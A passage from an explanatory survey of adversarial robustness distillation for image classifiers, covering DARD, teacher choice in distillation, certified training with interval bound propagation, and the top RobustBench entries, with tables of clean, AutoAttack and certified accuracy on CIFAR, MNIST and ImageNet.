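Later methods mostly change how the teacher is used. RSLAD (2021) uses the teacher's soft labels both to search for altered pictures and to train on them. AdaAD (2023) includes the teacher's own response in that search. IGDM (2025) also trains the student to match the teacher's gradients indirectly.

In *DARD* (Dice Adversarial Robustness Distillation), Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made two other changes. First, the attack is a form of PGD that uses Dice loss, a measure of overlap common in image segmentation. It initially concentrates on pictures the student still classifies correctly, then gradually gives more weight to those the student misclassifies. Second, the soft label is the average of the teacher's predictions for the original and altered pictures. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.8 on one and 0.5 on the other, the label for "cat" is 0.65.

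They tested a ResNet-18 student at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 0.00% | 75.01% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 81.33% | 46.63% | 58.59% | 20.85% |
| ARD | 84.01% | 45.78% | 59.50% | 21.54% |
| DARD | 83.56% | 47.75% | 61.13% | 23.44% |

DARD improves on adversarial training by about one point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two and a half on CIFAR-100, with better clean accuracy on both. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still ten points below that of ordinary training, although Zou and colleagues say it eliminates the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The method is also hard to reproduce from the paper because the printed loss doesn't match the text. The loss uses the teacher's predictions for the original pictures only and adds a term for the correct label, while the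 text describes averaged predictions and training on altered pictures alone.

### Why the strongest teachers disappoint

One would expect a more robust teacher to produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used RSLAD to train the same ResNet-18 student with several teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard. These are the CIFAR-10 results for four of those teachers, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

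| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |

The weakest teacher produced the best student, and two of the four students did worse than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher (46.46%). Teacher size does not explain this, since the smallest teacher, WideResNet-28-10, produced the worst student.

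The last column fits better. It gives the share of training images for which a change designed to fool the student also disturbs the teacher, much as a change designed to fool the teacher would. When the change does not affect the teacher's output, the teacher's label is very confident and gives the student little more information than a hard label would. Students trained on such labels overfitted badly.

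Lee and Chung's remedy, SAAD, gives more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain after the attack. With the strongest teacher, it raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.34%, against 44.94% for IGDM, the best of the earlier distillation methods they tested. Black-box attacks did less damage than AutoAttack to a student trained with a different teacher, which kept 58.61% accuracy under the black-box Square Attack and 50.35% under AutoAttack. This is the usual pattern, but defensively distilled networks showed the reverse.

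Choosing a suitable teacher still mattered more than the weighting. With a less robust but less confident teacher, SAAD reached 52.69% and IGDM 52.55%.

A second paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), looks for the cause in the training pictures. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of several designs, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. All 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. The number was 8,979 for the smaller MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. A small network therefore seems unable to learn some pictures robustly that a larger one can.

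On these pictures, a strong teacher may be confident because of features that the student cannot represent. The student can then match the label only by memorising noise. Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network, and that a teacher which is uncertain about such pictures avoids the problem. The proof assumes that the student cannot represent the difficult feature, so it shows that the mechanism is possible, not that it explains every failure. They also find that a teacher's uncertainty on the difficult pictures predicts how robust its student will be, which gives a practical way to choose a teacher before training the student.

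Even the best of these students do no better than small networks trained in other ways. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 with 52.48% robust accuracy that was trained with better data augmentation but without extra data or, judging by the paper's title, a teacher. A network of similar size trained on 100 million additional synthetic images reached 58.50%.

### Distillation for certified robustness

All these robust accuracies are upper bounds. Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove. Its main tool is interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with the range of values it can take under attack and computes the resulting range for each unit, layer by layer. For example, if one pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, another between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges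 of the logits after the last layer give a worst case that no attack can exceed.

The ranges are usually too wide, because each layer treats its inputs as if they could all be at their worst at once. Training on this bound alone gives provable networks with poor accuracy. PGD has the opposite fault, since it can underestimate the worst case. Melis and colleagues combine the two in a method called AD-CERT:

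$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{interval}}$$

The first term is robust distillation at temperature 1, and the second is the worst-case loss the intervals allow. The teacher and student have the same seven-layer design. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the budget alters the label.

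| Dataset and budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Best earlier certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 27.88% |

(The last column covers ReLU networks. SortNet, which uses a different design, has 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.)

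The improvements are at most half a point. The narrow bounds on the student's robust accuracy are more valuable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so no future attack can lower the measured 36.69% by more than 0.85 points. The verifier could prove almost nothing about the teacher, which had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, this provability came with a large drop in clean accuracy, with the student twenty points below the teacher's 73.55%.

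### The best defended networks

The leading networks on RobustBench are large and adversarially trained. The table lists the top entries by robust accuracy. It also includes a second CIFAR-10 network to show why the last column matters.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
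| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points. An adaptive attack lowered the network's robust accuracy below that of the original network by approximating the operation's gradient, a technique Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The same attack reduced the robust accuracy of a RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100 from 44.78% to 42.25%. Bunzel reports only the AutoAttack figure for the ImageNet network, 62.12%, so it may well be two or three points too high.

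Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' network. The current leader was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times as many as the dataset's own training set contains. Changes of at most eight brightness levels still turn a correct answer into a wrong one on 20% of all test pictures. On ImageNet, changes of at most four levels do so on about 17%.

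Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel puts the best undefended networks at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. On average, robust networks score 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Bunzel also noted in July 2026 that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records may not reflect more recent progress.
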